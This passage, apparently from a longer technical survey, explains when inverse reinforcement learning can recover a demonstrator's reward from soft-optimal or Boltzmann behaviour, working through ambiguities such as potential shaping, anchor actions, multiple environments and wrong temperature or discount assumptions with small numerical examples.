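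An observer could still reject the model for other reasons. If the demonstrator never takes an available action, log π is minus infinity and no finite reward fits. If its choices depend on its earlier actions as well as the current state, it isn't following the kind of policy the model assumes. Rust's test for independent shocks was designed to detect this. Neither check provides much evidence about whether the demonstrator trades reward against entropy.

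In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied a more general version of the problem. They described a person by a reward and a planner, which is the procedure that turns rewards into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer knows the person's policy, which is deterministic in their setting, and wants to split it into these two parts.

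Without assumptions about the planner, every reward fits every policy. The proof takes one line: for any reward, there is a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. They list three simple explanations that always work:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for each action they take and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
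- The person gets −1 for each action they take and 0 for the others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The three explanations above add only a few instructions to the policy's program, so they are already close to the minimum. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would probably be longer. This argument depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because one could invent a language in which the true explanation is very short.

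Soft optimality avoids this problem by assuming almost everything about the planner, but part of the ambiguity is still visible. If we reverse the signs of the temperature and all the rewards, the Q-values change sign too, and the policy, which depends on Q/λ, stays the same. In the two-state example, a demonstrator with λ = −1 and rewards of 0.223 for staying in A and 1.609 for moving prefers low rewards and behaves exactly like the original. Watching the demonstrator in more environments wouldn't help, because the reversal works in all of them. Only the assumption that λ is positive rules out the reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no observation of behaviour can establish them.

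### Rewards that depend on what happens next

So far the reward has depended on the state and the action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) also lets it depend on the next state. This adds another ambiguity, because a demonstrator who chooses an action before knowing the next state responds only to the average reward over the possible next states.

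Cycling gets the commuter to work on time six days in ten. Their reward of −1 for cycling could be the same every day because they dislike the effort, or it could be the average of −5 on days when they arrive on time and 5 on days when they're late, since 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1. The Q-value for cycling is 4.4 in both cases, so the commuter behaves the same way. If a new cycle lane gets them there on time nine days in ten, the average reward falls to −4 in the second case but stays at −1 in the first.

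Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S'-redistribution. They proved that a soft-optimal policy and the Boltzmann policy over Q\* each determine the reward up to S'-redistribution and potential shaping. S'-redistribution remains possible even when the observer knows the Q-function exactly, so a better method for recovering Q from the policy wouldn't remove this ambiguity.

This ambiguity severely limits what we can predict in new environments. If the transition probabilities for a state and action change, we can pick any number and find a reward that fits the old behaviour and has that number as its average for that state and action in the new environment. In the cycling example, we can choose two rewards to satisfy two equations, one fixing the old average at −1 and the other setting the new average to any number.

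The ambiguity disappears if the analyst assumes that rewards depend only on the state and the action. The analyst can still describe behaviour in a single environment equally well under this assumption, because only the average reward for each state and action matters there. But the assumption is substantive when predicting behaviour in other environments, since it implies that the demonstrator doesn't care about the result of an action except through the value of the state it leads to.

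### Fixing the reward of one action

The most direct way to remove the n free values is to supply n numbers, as Magnac and Thesmar did with a reference action. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) brought this approach to inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks. It assumes that the observer knows the reward of one anchor action in every state. A natural anchor is doing nothing, with a reward of zero.

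PQR stands for policy, Q-function and reward, which the method estimates in that order. For the anchor action, the soft value of the next state is Q(s', anchor) − λ log π(anchor|s'), so the soft Bellman equation becomes

Q(s, anchor) = r(s, anchor) + γ Σ P(s'|s, anchor) [Q(s', anchor) − λ log π(anchor|s')].

The only unknowns are the anchor's Q-values, and repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to them. The log ratios of the probabilities then give the other Q-values, and the inverse soft Bellman operator gives the rewards.

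In the two-state example, let staying be the anchor with a reward of zero. The equation for A is Q = 0.5 × (Q + 0.223), so Q(A, stay) = 0.223. In the same way, Q(B, stay) = 0.693. Moving from A is worth log 4 less than staying there, so Q(A, move) = 0.223 − 1.386 = −1.163. The soft value of B is 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386, and therefore

r(A, move) = −1.163 − 0.5 × 1.386 = −1.856.

For B, the same steps give r(B, move) = 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.470. The figure of −1.856 also appeared in the comparison of plans, because if staying earns nothing, the difference between moving once and never moving must come entirely from the reward for moving.

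The accuracy of the inferred rewards depends on the anchor. If we assume instead that moving earns zero in both states, the reward for staying is 1.081 in A and 0.305 in B. Staying in B then earns more immediate reward than moving, whereas under the first anchor it earned less.

An error in the anchor's reward does no harm if it is the same in every state, because it adds the same constant to all the rewards. Errors that differ between states can grow. Suppose staying in B actually earns −1 instead of 0. The true reward for moving from B is then −1.530, but the observer infers 0.470. An error of 1 has become an error of 2, or 1/(1 − γ), because the demonstrator who stays in B would collect the mistaken reward again at every later step. With γ = 0.9, it would become an error of 10. (A wrong temperature can also distort an anchored reward, depending on whether the anchor's reward is zero.)

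Geng and colleagues proved that the method recovers the true reward if the anchor is right and the observer knows the policy and transitions exactly, but they warn that it may fail if the anchor is wrong. In simulations with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, both known to the observer, their method recovered rewards more accurately than three alternatives. The anchor assumption was true by design, and only their method used it. To compensate, they shifted the other methods' estimates so that the anchor earned zero in every state. This removes the part of the shaping that depends on the current state but not the part that depends on the next state. In the two-state example, shifting the first column of the table this way gives −1.386 and 0 for moving, instead of −1.856 and 0.470.

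Geng and colleagues also applied the method to 11 airlines choosing which of 1,770 routes between American cities to enter, with a reward of zero for staying out. The five routes with the highest inferred rewards for American Airlines all involved Dallas, its largest hub. The researchers then used the rewards to predict how entry would change if the number of non-stop competitors on each route rose from five to nine. In the predictions, most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. The researchers attributed this to influences that were missing from their data and that an anchor can't correct for, such as whatever makes a route attractive to several airlines at once.

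An observer who doesn't know any single action's reward may still know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, and van der Laan and colleagues proved that this is enough to determine the rewards. An anchor action is the case in which the reference policy always takes the same action. The observer can also assume that the rewards in each state add up to zero, or measure the average in separate data where rewards are visible. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) singles out the case of a known policy with an expected reward of zero.

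### Watching the same preferences in different circumstances

The free values arise because a Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of the future. An observer can separate the two by watching demonstrators who have the same reward function but discount the future differently or face different transition dynamics.

Suppose the true rewards in the two-state example are zero for staying, −1.856 for moving from A and 0.470 for moving from B. A second demonstrator with these rewards and γ = 0 would care only about immediate reward, so it would stay 86% of the time in A and 38% in B. The log odds of staying are then 1.856 in A and −0.470 in B, and these are exactly the differences between the immediate rewards. For the first demonstrator, the log odds in A are 1.386 and include the future, so

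v(A) − v(B) = (1.386 − 1.856)/0.5 = −0.94.

Putting this into the formula determines all four rewards up to one constant shared by every state. If the true rewards had been those in the first column of the table, the second demonstrator would have behaved just like the first.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version. For two demonstrators with the same reward and temperature, the two formulas for the reward must agree for every state and action:

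λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) v₁(s') = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) v₂(s').

These are nk linear equations in the 2n unknown values v₁ and v₂. If the environments differ enough, either the equations have no solution or they determine the reward up to a single constant. In their formulation, it was hard to check whether the environments differ enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Rolland and colleagues, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can test. The matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the shared constant undetermined. If only the discount factors differ, the matrix formed by stacking the differences between the actions' transition matrices must have rank n − 1. The two-state example satisfies this condition because staying and moving lead to different states.

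A second demonstrator also makes it possible to refute the model. In the example, the log odds of staying in A and in B must add up to the same number for both demonstrators, because future value raises one by as much as it lowers the other. Both totals are 1.386 (1.386 + 0 for the first demonstrator and 1.856 − 0.470 for the second). If they differed, no shared reward and temperature could explain both policies. The check passes whatever the shared temperature is, because multiplying λ, v₁ and v₂ by the same number preserves every equation.

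Suitable demonstrators are hard to find, because two people who differ greatly in patience may well want different things too. The observer also has to know both discount factors. Even when the rank condition holds, small errors can matter a great deal if the demonstrators are too similar. In the two-state example, the observer calculates v by dividing by the difference between the discount factors. If these were 0.5 and 0.45 instead of 0.5 and 0, the observer would divide by 0.05 instead of 0.5. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive the equations are to such errors.

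Some preferences can't be inferred however many demonstrators there are. Rolland and colleagues proved this for any environment with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. Suppose the commuter's state includes the weather. Neither a commuter who loves sunshine nor one who hates it can change the weather, so if they are otherwise alike, they behave the same in every such environment. The difference between them doesn't matter for predicting how they travel, but it would matter for predicting whether they would move to a sunnier city.

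### Watching behaviour change before a deadline

A single demonstrator can provide the necessary variation if the problem ends at a known time. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies problems with a fixed number of steps, predictable transitions and rewards that don't change over time. The path formula applies because transitions are predictable, so comparing path probabilities reveals the differences in total reward between paths with the same starting state. These differences determine the reward of each step, up to a constant, if the available paths are varied enough.

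In the two-state example, two decisions are enough to determine the rewards up to a shared constant. Suppose the demonstrator starts in A, decides twice, and gets nothing afterwards. No rewards follow the second decision, so its log odds in each state reveal the difference between the rewards for staying and moving. The first decision in A also depends on what comes next, which reveals how much better it is to have one step left in A than in B. This gives three equations for four rewards, leaving only the constant undetermined. The final decision gives the same information as the demonstrator with γ = 0.

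Kim and colleagues also describe a case where random transitions prevent this. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, the demonstrator can't influence which state comes next. A demonstrator who strongly prefers one state then acts at random, just like one who has no preference. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random transitions, provided that the actions differ enough in their effects and the observer knows the reward at the end. The observer also needs to see many episodes, since each contains only one last decision. The method fails if the demonstrator's preferences change as the deadline approaches, because a change in behaviour could then come from either the new preferences or the shorter time left.

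### Rewards that depend only on the state

Many methods assume that the reward depends on the state and not on the action. This leaves n unknown rewards instead of nk, but a policy may then have no compatible reward at all. Cao and colleagues showed that a suitable reward exists exactly when some v satisfies

λ log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,b)] v(s')

for every state and every pair of actions a and b. In other words, the values of the next states must account for all the demonstrator's preferences between actions.

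No reward of this kind fits the two-state example. The 80/20 split in A requires v(A) to exceed v(B) by 2.77, but the even split in B requires them to be equal. A demonstrator who cared only about where it was would have to move from B as often as it stays in A. Changing λ only rescales v, so it can't remove the conflict. Restricting the reward can therefore lead an observer to reject the model, but not to prefer one temperature over another.

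When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to satisfying the equations. In the example, this gives v(A) − v(B) = 1.386 and, in both states, an immediate reward 0.693 higher for staying than for moving. Under this reward, which depends least on the action, the demonstrator mildly dislikes moving.

If a state-only reward exists, the observer can determine it up to a constant under the same rank condition as for two discount factors. Cao and colleagues show that this becomes a condition on how states are connected if transitions are predictable or the actions' effects are varied enough. Two states are linked if the demonstrator could reach either of them in one step from the same earlier state, and chains of these links must connect all the states. In the commute, arriving on time and arriving late are linked because both can follow from leaving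 home. Neither is linked to being at home, so an observer couldn't tell how much the commuter likes being at home compared with being at work.

When the assumption is false, it leads to wrong reward estimates. An observer who saw the commuter take the train on 80% of days, and ruled out any reward for the journey itself, would attribute the whole gap of 1.7 in Q-values to punctuality. Dividing that gap by 0.27, they would conclude that arriving on time is worth 6.3 more than arriving late, when the true difference is 10. The estimate is too low because it ignores the commuter's reluctance to pay the train fare, which offsets part of the value of punctuality in the Q-values.

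### Asking for comparisons

An observer can also ask the demonstrator which of two short sequences of steps they prefer. Skalse and colleagues modelled the answers with the logit rule, using each sequence's total discounted reward as its utility. If the questions cover every possible pair of sequences, the answers determine the reward of every transition that can happen. Potential shaping no longer leaves these rewards ambiguous, because the observer can compare single steps directly, such as staying in A and moving from B. Comparing a step with an empty sequence, whose total is zero, also fixes the shared constant.

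Random mistakes in the answers make this possible. If people always picked the better sequence, we could learn only an ordering from their answers, as with exactly optimal behaviour. The result therefore needs its own assumption about noise, with a known temperature, and enough repeated answers to measure each probability. The questions should also cover parts of journeys, because if people compare only complete journeys, their answers still allow potential shaping, as long as Φ has the same value in every starting state.

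### Choosing one reward by convention

Without this extra information, an analyst can still report one compatible reward. Setting v = 0 gives the simplest one, r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s). Van der Laan and colleagues use this log-policy reward for calculations that give the same answer under every compatible reward, such as comparing policies in the original environment.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the compatible reward with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run. IQ-Learn makes nearly the same choice when its χ² penalty becomes very weak, but it gives less weight to later visits. Exactly one compatible reward always has the smallest average square, so statisticians can study how the error in estimating it changes as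 the data grow. Belomestny and colleagues present this reward as a representative of the compatible rewards and don't claim it is the true one.

The table compares these conventions with the anchored rewards in the two-state example. All five rows reproduce the observed policy exactly. The last column gives the predicted probability of choosing "stay" in B once the way out is blocked.

| Choice | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B | "Stay" in B when blocked |
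|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy reward | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.693 | −0.693 | 50% |
| Smallest average square | 0.366 | −0.902 | −0.222 | −0.340 | 53% |
| Rewards in each state add to zero | 0.637 | −0.637 | 0.056 | −0.056 | 53% |
| Staying earns zero | 0 | −1.856 | 0 | 0.470 | 38% |
| Moving earns zero | 1.081 | 0 | 0.305 | 0 | 58% |

The predictions in the first three rows are similar, but this isn't evidence that they are right, because all three come from conventions that use no information about what the demonstrator wants.

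The log-policy reward is a poor basis for predicting behaviour when the environment changes. With v = 0, the terms containing the transitions and the discount factor vanish from the formula, so the reward produces the same policy in every environment with the same states and actions. This reward is the soft counterpart of Armstrong and Mindermann's second explanation. For the commuter, it predicts that they will still take the train on 80% of days after the timetable gets worse, when in fact they would take it on 18%.

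## When a wrong temperature only rescales the reward, and when it distorts it

Every compatible reward contains the term λ log π(a|s), and data from a single environment can't reveal λ. The observer has to assume a temperature λ', which may differ from the demonstrator's true λ. The simplest case is a demonstrator whose temperature is the same in every state and at every time, watched by an observer who gets everything else right. (Temperatures that vary cause further problems, which the next section covers.)

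### Why the ranking of policies survives

Let r be the true reward and v the demonstrator's true soft value. The formula for compatible rewards gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v(s').

An observer who assumes λ' infers a reward r' with a soft value v' of its own:

r'(s,a) = λ' log π(a|s) + v'(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) v'(s').

Let c = λ'/λ. Multiplying the first equation by c turns its first term into λ' log π(a|s), the same as in the second. Subtracting then gives

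r'(s,a) = c r(s,a) + w(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) w(s'), where w = v' − cv.

Every reward the observer could infer is therefore c times the true reward plus potential shaping. When we add up discounted rewards along a path, the w terms cancel except at the start, so a policy's expected total under r' is c times its expected total under r, plus the average of w over the starting states. That average is the same for all policies and c is positive, so r' and r rank the policies identically.

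In the two-state example from the last section, the demonstrator has λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and stays 80% of the time in A and 50% of the time in B. Staying in A forever is better by 1.856 than moving to B and staying there. An observer who assumes λ' = 3 infers a difference of 5.568, whatever v' they choose. In the commuter example, an observer who doubles the temperature from 1.23 to 2.46 infers that the train's Q-value exceeds the bicycle's by 3.4 instead of 1.7.

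### Which errors each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023) asked in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* which other mistakes about the demonstrator are equally harmless. In their framework, the observer assumes one rule for turning rewards into policies, the demonstrator follows another, and the observer finds a reward that produces the observed policy under the assumed rule. The assumed rule tolerates the error if every reward found this way is equivalent to the true one. Two rewards are equivalent under their strict test if they rank all policies the same way, and under their weaker test if they have the same optimal policies.

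| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann policy over Q\* | A wrong temperature, and nothing else | Any, if the demonstrator uses every action and uses the best ones most |
| Soft optimality | A wrong temperature, and nothing else | A wrong temperature, and some others with no simple description |

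The results for the two Boltzmann models follow from Skalse and Abate's theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S'-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number c. Potential shaping and S'-redistribution don't affect the demonstrator's policy under either model. Multiplying the reward by c has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by c. So if an error always preserves the ranking, the demonstrator must be following the assumed model at some other temperature.

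That other temperature may depend on the demonstrator's reward function. A satisficing commuter who always accepts the same average shortfall would have a higher temperature if more were at stake. The observer would still rank the policies correctly, but the sizes of the inferred rewards would not be comparable between commuters.

Exact optimality fails for a different reason. In each state of the two-state example, a perfect agent might stay, move or do either, so there are nine possible observations but infinitely many rankings. The observer therefore can't recover the ranking even when the agent is optimal. The observer can recover the set of optimal policies if the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time. But each of the nine observations then corresponds to a different set, so any error that changes the observation also changes the conclusion. A Boltzmann policy carries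 information about both the ranking and the scale of the reward. A wrong temperature distorts only the information about scale, which doesn't affect the ranking.

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate argued that other models of noisy choice should behave similarly. Suppose a model's policy varies continuously with the reward but doesn't change when we multiply the reward by a positive number. We could then shrink any reward towards zero without changing the policy, so by continuity every reward must give the same policy as a reward of zero. Any useful continuous model must therefore respond to the scale of at least some rewards.

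Assuming a Boltzmann policy over Q\* can pass the weaker test even when the demonstrator follows a different policy. For example, it gives the correct optimal policies for a demonstrator who takes the best action 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. But it can fail for a soft-optimal demonstrator, who may prefer an inferior action because it leads to more options. In the earlier problem where action L leads to three worthless actions and R leads to one, suppose L also has a penalty of 0.5λ. R is now the better action, but the soft Q-value of L is still higher by 0.989λ − 0.5λ = 0.489λ, so a soft-optimal demonstrator chooses L 62% of the time. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann policy over Q\* will conclude that L is better, whatever temperature they assume.

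### What else the observer has to get right

The guarantee assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the observer may get the ranking wrong even at the correct temperature. If a demonstrator chooses one of two actions 50.1% of the time, a small sampling error can make the other look better. Skalse and Abate proved that no continuous model can rule out large errors in the ranking when the policy is slightly wrong. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, so it may matter little for a demonstrator with strong preferences.

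The observer also needs the right transitions and discount factor. Suppose the observer of the two-state demonstrator assumes γ = 0.45 instead of 0.5 and has no other information about the rewards. One compatible reward has v'(A) = −20 and v'(B) = 0:

| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | −11.223 | −21.609 | −0.693 | 8.307 |

With the true discount factor, staying in A forever is worth −22.45 under this reward, and moving to B and staying there is worth −22.30. Leaving A is therefore better under this reward, although staying is better by 1.856 under the demonstrator's true reward. Skalse and Abate showed that, however small the error in the discount factor or the transitions, the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to be within any distance below 0.5 of the true reward, on a scale where the maximum distance is 1. This is a worst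 case, since it allows the observer to choose any compatible reward. The log-policy reward doesn't contain γ, so an observer who reported that one would still rank the policies correctly.

Finally, the demonstrator must take every action with positive probability, since otherwise no finite reward fits the behaviour. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action the demonstrator never takes as rare rather than impossible, but the size of the inferred reward then depends on the probability the algorithm assigns to that action.

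### Planning at a different temperature

A ranking is enough for a planner who wants the best policy in the original environment. A planner who adds an entropy bonus also needs the scale. Let λₚ be the planner's temperature. Multiplying a reward by c and planning at λₚ gives the same policy as keeping the reward and planning at λₚ/c, because dividing every term of the soft Bellman equation by c leaves an equation of the same form. Shaping doesn't change the policy either. The planner who uses r' at λₚ therefore behaves like one who uses the true reward at

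λₚ/c = λₚ × λ/λ'.

If the planner uses the observer's temperature, λₚ = λ', the result is the demonstrator's own policy, even if that temperature is wrong. The error doesn't affect a planner that maximises reward alone either, because its temperature is zero, and zero divided by c is still zero.

Problems arise when a planner uses the true temperature with a reward inferred at the wrong one. Suppose the observer assumes three times the commuter's true temperature. The odds in favour of the train then rise from 4 to 4³ = 64, so the planner takes it on 98% of days instead of 80%. If the observer had assumed a third of the true temperature, the planner would take it on 61% of days.

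In problems with several steps, a wrong temperature can create preferences the demonstrator didn't have, as well as sharpen existing ones. With λ = 1, λ' = 3 and λₚ = 1 in the two-state example, the planner stays in A 99% of the time. In B, where the demonstrator chose evenly, the planner stays only 39% of the time. Moving from B to A is more attractive to the planner because it acts at an effective temperature of one third and will nearly always stay in A once there.

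### Adding a penalty in fixed units

Suppose a booking service chooses the commuter's transport by maximising the inferred reward minus an environmental charge of 2.5 for each train journey. The charge is in the units of the true reward, in which the fare is 2. With the true reward, the charge turns the train's advantage of 1.7 into a disadvantage of 0.8, so the service should book the bicycle. An observer who assumed twice the true temperature inferred an advantage of 3.4. If the service uses that inferred reward, the train is still ahead by 0.9 after the charge, so the service books the train.

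The decision changes because the observer's mistake multiplies the reward by c but leaves the charge unchanged. For a true advantage of g, the wrong temperature reverses the decision whenever the charge lies between g and cg, a range that widens as the error grows. A temperature that is too low causes the opposite mistake. At half the true temperature, the inferred advantage is 0.85, so a charge of 1 would wrongly make the bicycle look like the better choice.

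Using the same wrong temperature for inference and prediction no longer helps. If the city imposed the charge directly on the commuter, they would take the train on 34% of days. The observer with twice the true temperature would predict log odds of 0.9/2.46, or the train on 59% of days. Converting the reward into units with an outside meaning, as Rust did for bus engines using company records, would solve this problem because the observer could then compare the reward directly with the charge.

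### Penalising large rewards

The observer's method may itself contain a number in fixed units. IQ-Learn's penalty on the squared reward is an example. With an assumed temperature λ', its objective is

E_D[r_Q − r_Q²/(4k)] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)],

where k replaces the earlier c as the penalty constant. To separate the effect of λ', write Q = λ'q, so that q measures values in units of the assumed temperature. The soft value and the reward are then λ' times those for q at a temperature of 1. Dividing the whole objective by λ' leaves

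E_D[r_q − λ' r_q²/(4k)] − (1 − γ) E[V_q(s₀)].

The fitted policy depends on λ' and k only through the ratio λ'/k, so tripling the assumed temperature has the same effect on the policy as tripling the strength of the penalty.

The table gives the solutions for the commuter with k = 1 and unlimited data. The last column shows the Q-value gap the observer would infer without the penalty, when the policy fits perfectly.

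| Assumed temperature, as a multiple of the true one | Days by train in the fitted policy | Inferred gap, train over bicycle | Gap without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 79% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 1/3 | 76% | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.14 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 64% | 2.16 | 5.10 |
| 10 | 57% | 3.22 | 17.0 |

Without the penalty, the gap rises in proportion to the assumed temperature, and the policy always matches the commuter's. With the penalty, raising the assumed temperature a hundredfold, from the first row to the last, raises the gap only twentyfold, and the fitted policy moves towards choosing at random. The fit keeps improving as the assumed temperature falls, even below the correct value, because the penalty becomes weaker. A researcher who tunes λ' for good imitation is therefore partly tuning the penalty. To change only the scale of the reward, the researcher would have to multiply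 k by the same factor as λ'.

A Bayesian prior on the size of the reward has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the only candidates were the commuter's true rewards and a reward of zero for everything, and four days by train and one by bicycle gave the true rewards a probability of 72%. An observer who assumed a third of the true temperature would expect a commuter with the true rewards to take the train on 98.5% of days. The one day of cycling would then count heavily against the true rewards, and their probability would fall to 32%. If the commuter kept cycling one day in five, more data would make the observer practically certain that the rewards are all zero, because a 50% chance of taking the train fits the record better than a 98.5% chance.

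If the prior also allowed the true rewards divided by three, the observer could have inferred those. Skalse and Abate's theorems do not cover the two-candidate case, because they require some allowed reward to reproduce the observed policy exactly under the assumed model.

### Anchors that are not zero

An anchor action, whose reward the observer knows in every state, determines v'. If that known reward is zero everywhere, a wrong temperature multiplies all the other rewards by c, with no shaping. The inferred reward then ranks policies correctly in new environments too, and it predicts behaviour there correctly if the observer uses the same λ'.

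Geng and colleagues also used a zero anchor in their airline study and assumed λ = 1 by convention. If the rest of their model was right, a wrong temperature can't have caused the odd prediction that American Airlines would enter more routes as competition increased.

Geng and colleagues also tested wrong temperatures in simulations with a zero anchor. They assumed λ = 1 for demonstrators whose true temperatures were 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Their error measure, the average squared difference between the inferred and true rewards, rose significantly when the true temperature was 0.1, and they concluded that their method may be more sensitive to the temperature than to the discount factor. Rescaling alone would produce such a result. At a true temperature of 0.1, it makes the rewards ten times too large, so the squared error is (10 − 1)² = 81 times the average squared reward. At 0.5, it doubles the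 rewards, and the error equals the average squared reward. For ranking policies, the discount factor is the greater concern, because a wrong value may change the ranking, while a wrong temperature does not.

With a zero anchor, an observer who knows the true average reward can find the temperature. Geng and colleagues proposed running the method with λ = 1 and comparing the average inferred reward with the true average. In the two-state example with a reward of zero for staying, the average inferred reward per step at λ = 1 is −0.198. If the true average were −0.594, the temperature would be 3, the ratio of the two. This comparison can't work if the average is zero, and it will be unreliable if the average is close to zero.

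When the anchor's reward varies between states, a wrong temperature does more than rescale the others. Let u(s) be the discounted sum of rewards from always taking the anchor action, starting in state s. The observer calculates the soft value from the known anchor rewards and from the probabilities of the anchor action. The known rewards contribute u(s), which doesn't depend on the assumed temperature. The probabilities contribute an amount proportional to λ'. The inferred reward therefore has a fixed part, u(s) − γE[u(s')], and a part that is c times too large:

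r' − (u − γE[u(s')]) = c × [r − (u − γE[u(s')])].

Rearranging gives

r' = c r + (1 − c)(u − γE[u(s')]).

Geng and colleagues state this result with the anchor's current reward divided by 1 − γ in place of u. The two are equal only if the anchor's reward stays constant while the demonstrator keeps taking the anchor action. If the anchor has the same reward in every state, the extra term is a constant, which is harmless in a problem that never ends.

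Now suppose staying earns 1 in A and 0 in B, and the observer knows this. Staying forever then earns 2 in A and 0 in B, so u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 0. The behaviour is as before, with λ = 1, but the observer assumes λ' = 3.

| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.144 | 0 | −0.530 |
| Inferred reward | 1 | −3.569 | 0 | 0.410 |

For moving from B, the formula gives 3 × (−0.530) − 2 × (0 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.410. The observer has the anchor rewards exactly right, but infers a positive reward for the move itself when the true reward is negative.

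In the original environment, this doesn't affect the ranking. Moving from B to A and staying there is worth −0.530 + 0.5 × 2 = 0.470 under the true reward and 0.410 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.410 under the inferred one, three times as much. Staying in B forever is worth zero under both. The errors in the immediate rewards are potential shaping, so they cancel in any comparison between policies.

If the environment changes so that both actions in B lead to the same state, only the immediate rewards affect the choice in B. The true reward is higher for staying, but the inferred reward is higher for moving. The demonstrator would choose "stay" 63% of the time, while the observer, still using λ' = 3, would predict 47%. In this example, the preference reverses once the assumed temperature is more than 2.13 times the true one.

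Correct information about the anchor therefore does not protect against a wrong temperature. An observer who wrongly assumed a reward of zero for staying in either state would infer a reward of 0.470 for moving from B at the correct temperature, and 1.410 at λ' = 3. Both values have the wrong sign because of the anchor, not the temperature.

### Combining two environments

Watching two demonstrators with the same reward in different environments can determine that reward up to a constant. The method assumes that we know both temperatures, and Rolland and colleagues give both demonstrators the same λ. Suppose the observer's assumed temperatures are c₁ and c₂ times the true ones. The rewards inferred from the two demonstrators must then agree:

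c₁ r + w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a) w₁(s') = c₂ r + w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a) w₂(s').

If c₁ = c₂, the terms in r cancel, leaving a condition on shaping alone, which *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses to explain when two environments fail to identify a reward. They fail if non-trivial shaping in one can produce the same reward as non-trivial shaping in the other. If the environments differ enough to prevent this, w₁ and w₂ must be constants, and an observer who has the ratio of the two temperatures right recovers c₁ times the true reward plus a constant, even if the temperatures themselves are wrong.

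If c₁ and c₂ differ, a solution exists only when the true reward equals a difference between shaping terms in the two environments. When Rolland and colleagues' rank condition holds, such rewards form a subspace of dimension 2n − 1 in the nk-dimensional space of rewards, where n is the number of states and k the number of actions. A wrong ratio therefore makes the equations inconsistent for almost all rewards, and the mistake can be detected from exact data.

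The earlier check on a patient demonstrator (γ = 0.5) and an impatient one (γ = 0) in the two-state example compared their total log odds of staying in A and B. If their temperatures differ, we have to multiply each total by its temperature first:

λ₁ × (total log odds for the first) = λ₂ × (total log odds for the second).

The patient demonstrator's total is 1.386. Suppose the impatient demonstrator has the same rewards (zero for staying, −1.856 for moving from A and 0.470 for moving from B) but a temperature of 2. It stays 72% of the time in A and 44% of the time in B, and its total is 0.693. Because this is half the patient demonstrator's total, an observer who knew neither temperature could infer that the impatient demonstrator's temperature is twice as high.

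Some rewards give no such warning. Suppose that staying in A and moving from B each earn 1, and the other two actions earn nothing. At a temperature of 1, both demonstrators then stay 73% of the time in A and 27% in B. Each total is zero, so every ratio passes the test. An observer who assumes temperatures of 1 and 3 finds an exact solution, shown here with the constant chosen to make staying in A worth 1:

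| | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inferred reward | 1 | −2 | 2 | 5 |

The inferred reward ranks policies correctly for both demonstrators because it is compatible with the behaviour of each at some temperature, but it can fail in a third environment. If the way out of B is blocked and γ = 0.5, staying in A forever is worth 2 under both rewards. Moving to B and choosing the better action there is worth 1 under the true reward but 3 under the inferred one, so the observer would wrongly recommend leaving A.

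Sampling error makes inconsistency harder to recognise, because estimated frequencies rarely satisfy the equations exactly even with the right temperature ratio. An observer may therefore accept the closest fit. Suppose the observer assumes a temperature of 1 for both of the earlier demonstrators, whose true temperatures are 1 and 2. The least-squares solution spreads the mismatch evenly over the four log odds and makes the patient demonstrator's soft value 0.22 higher in A than in B, when it is actually 0.94 lower.

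## Demonstrators whose temperature varies: experiments from 2020 to 2026

An observer who assumes the wrong value for a constant temperature still ranks policies correctly in the original environment, but this is not guaranteed if the true temperature varies. One person may choose more carefully than another, the same person may concentrate harder in some situations, and some kinds of data are harder to provide without mistakes. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the temperature as known, as is usual, but warns that data from different experts or institutions may have different effective temperatures, and leaves estimating them to future work.

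### Pooling two people

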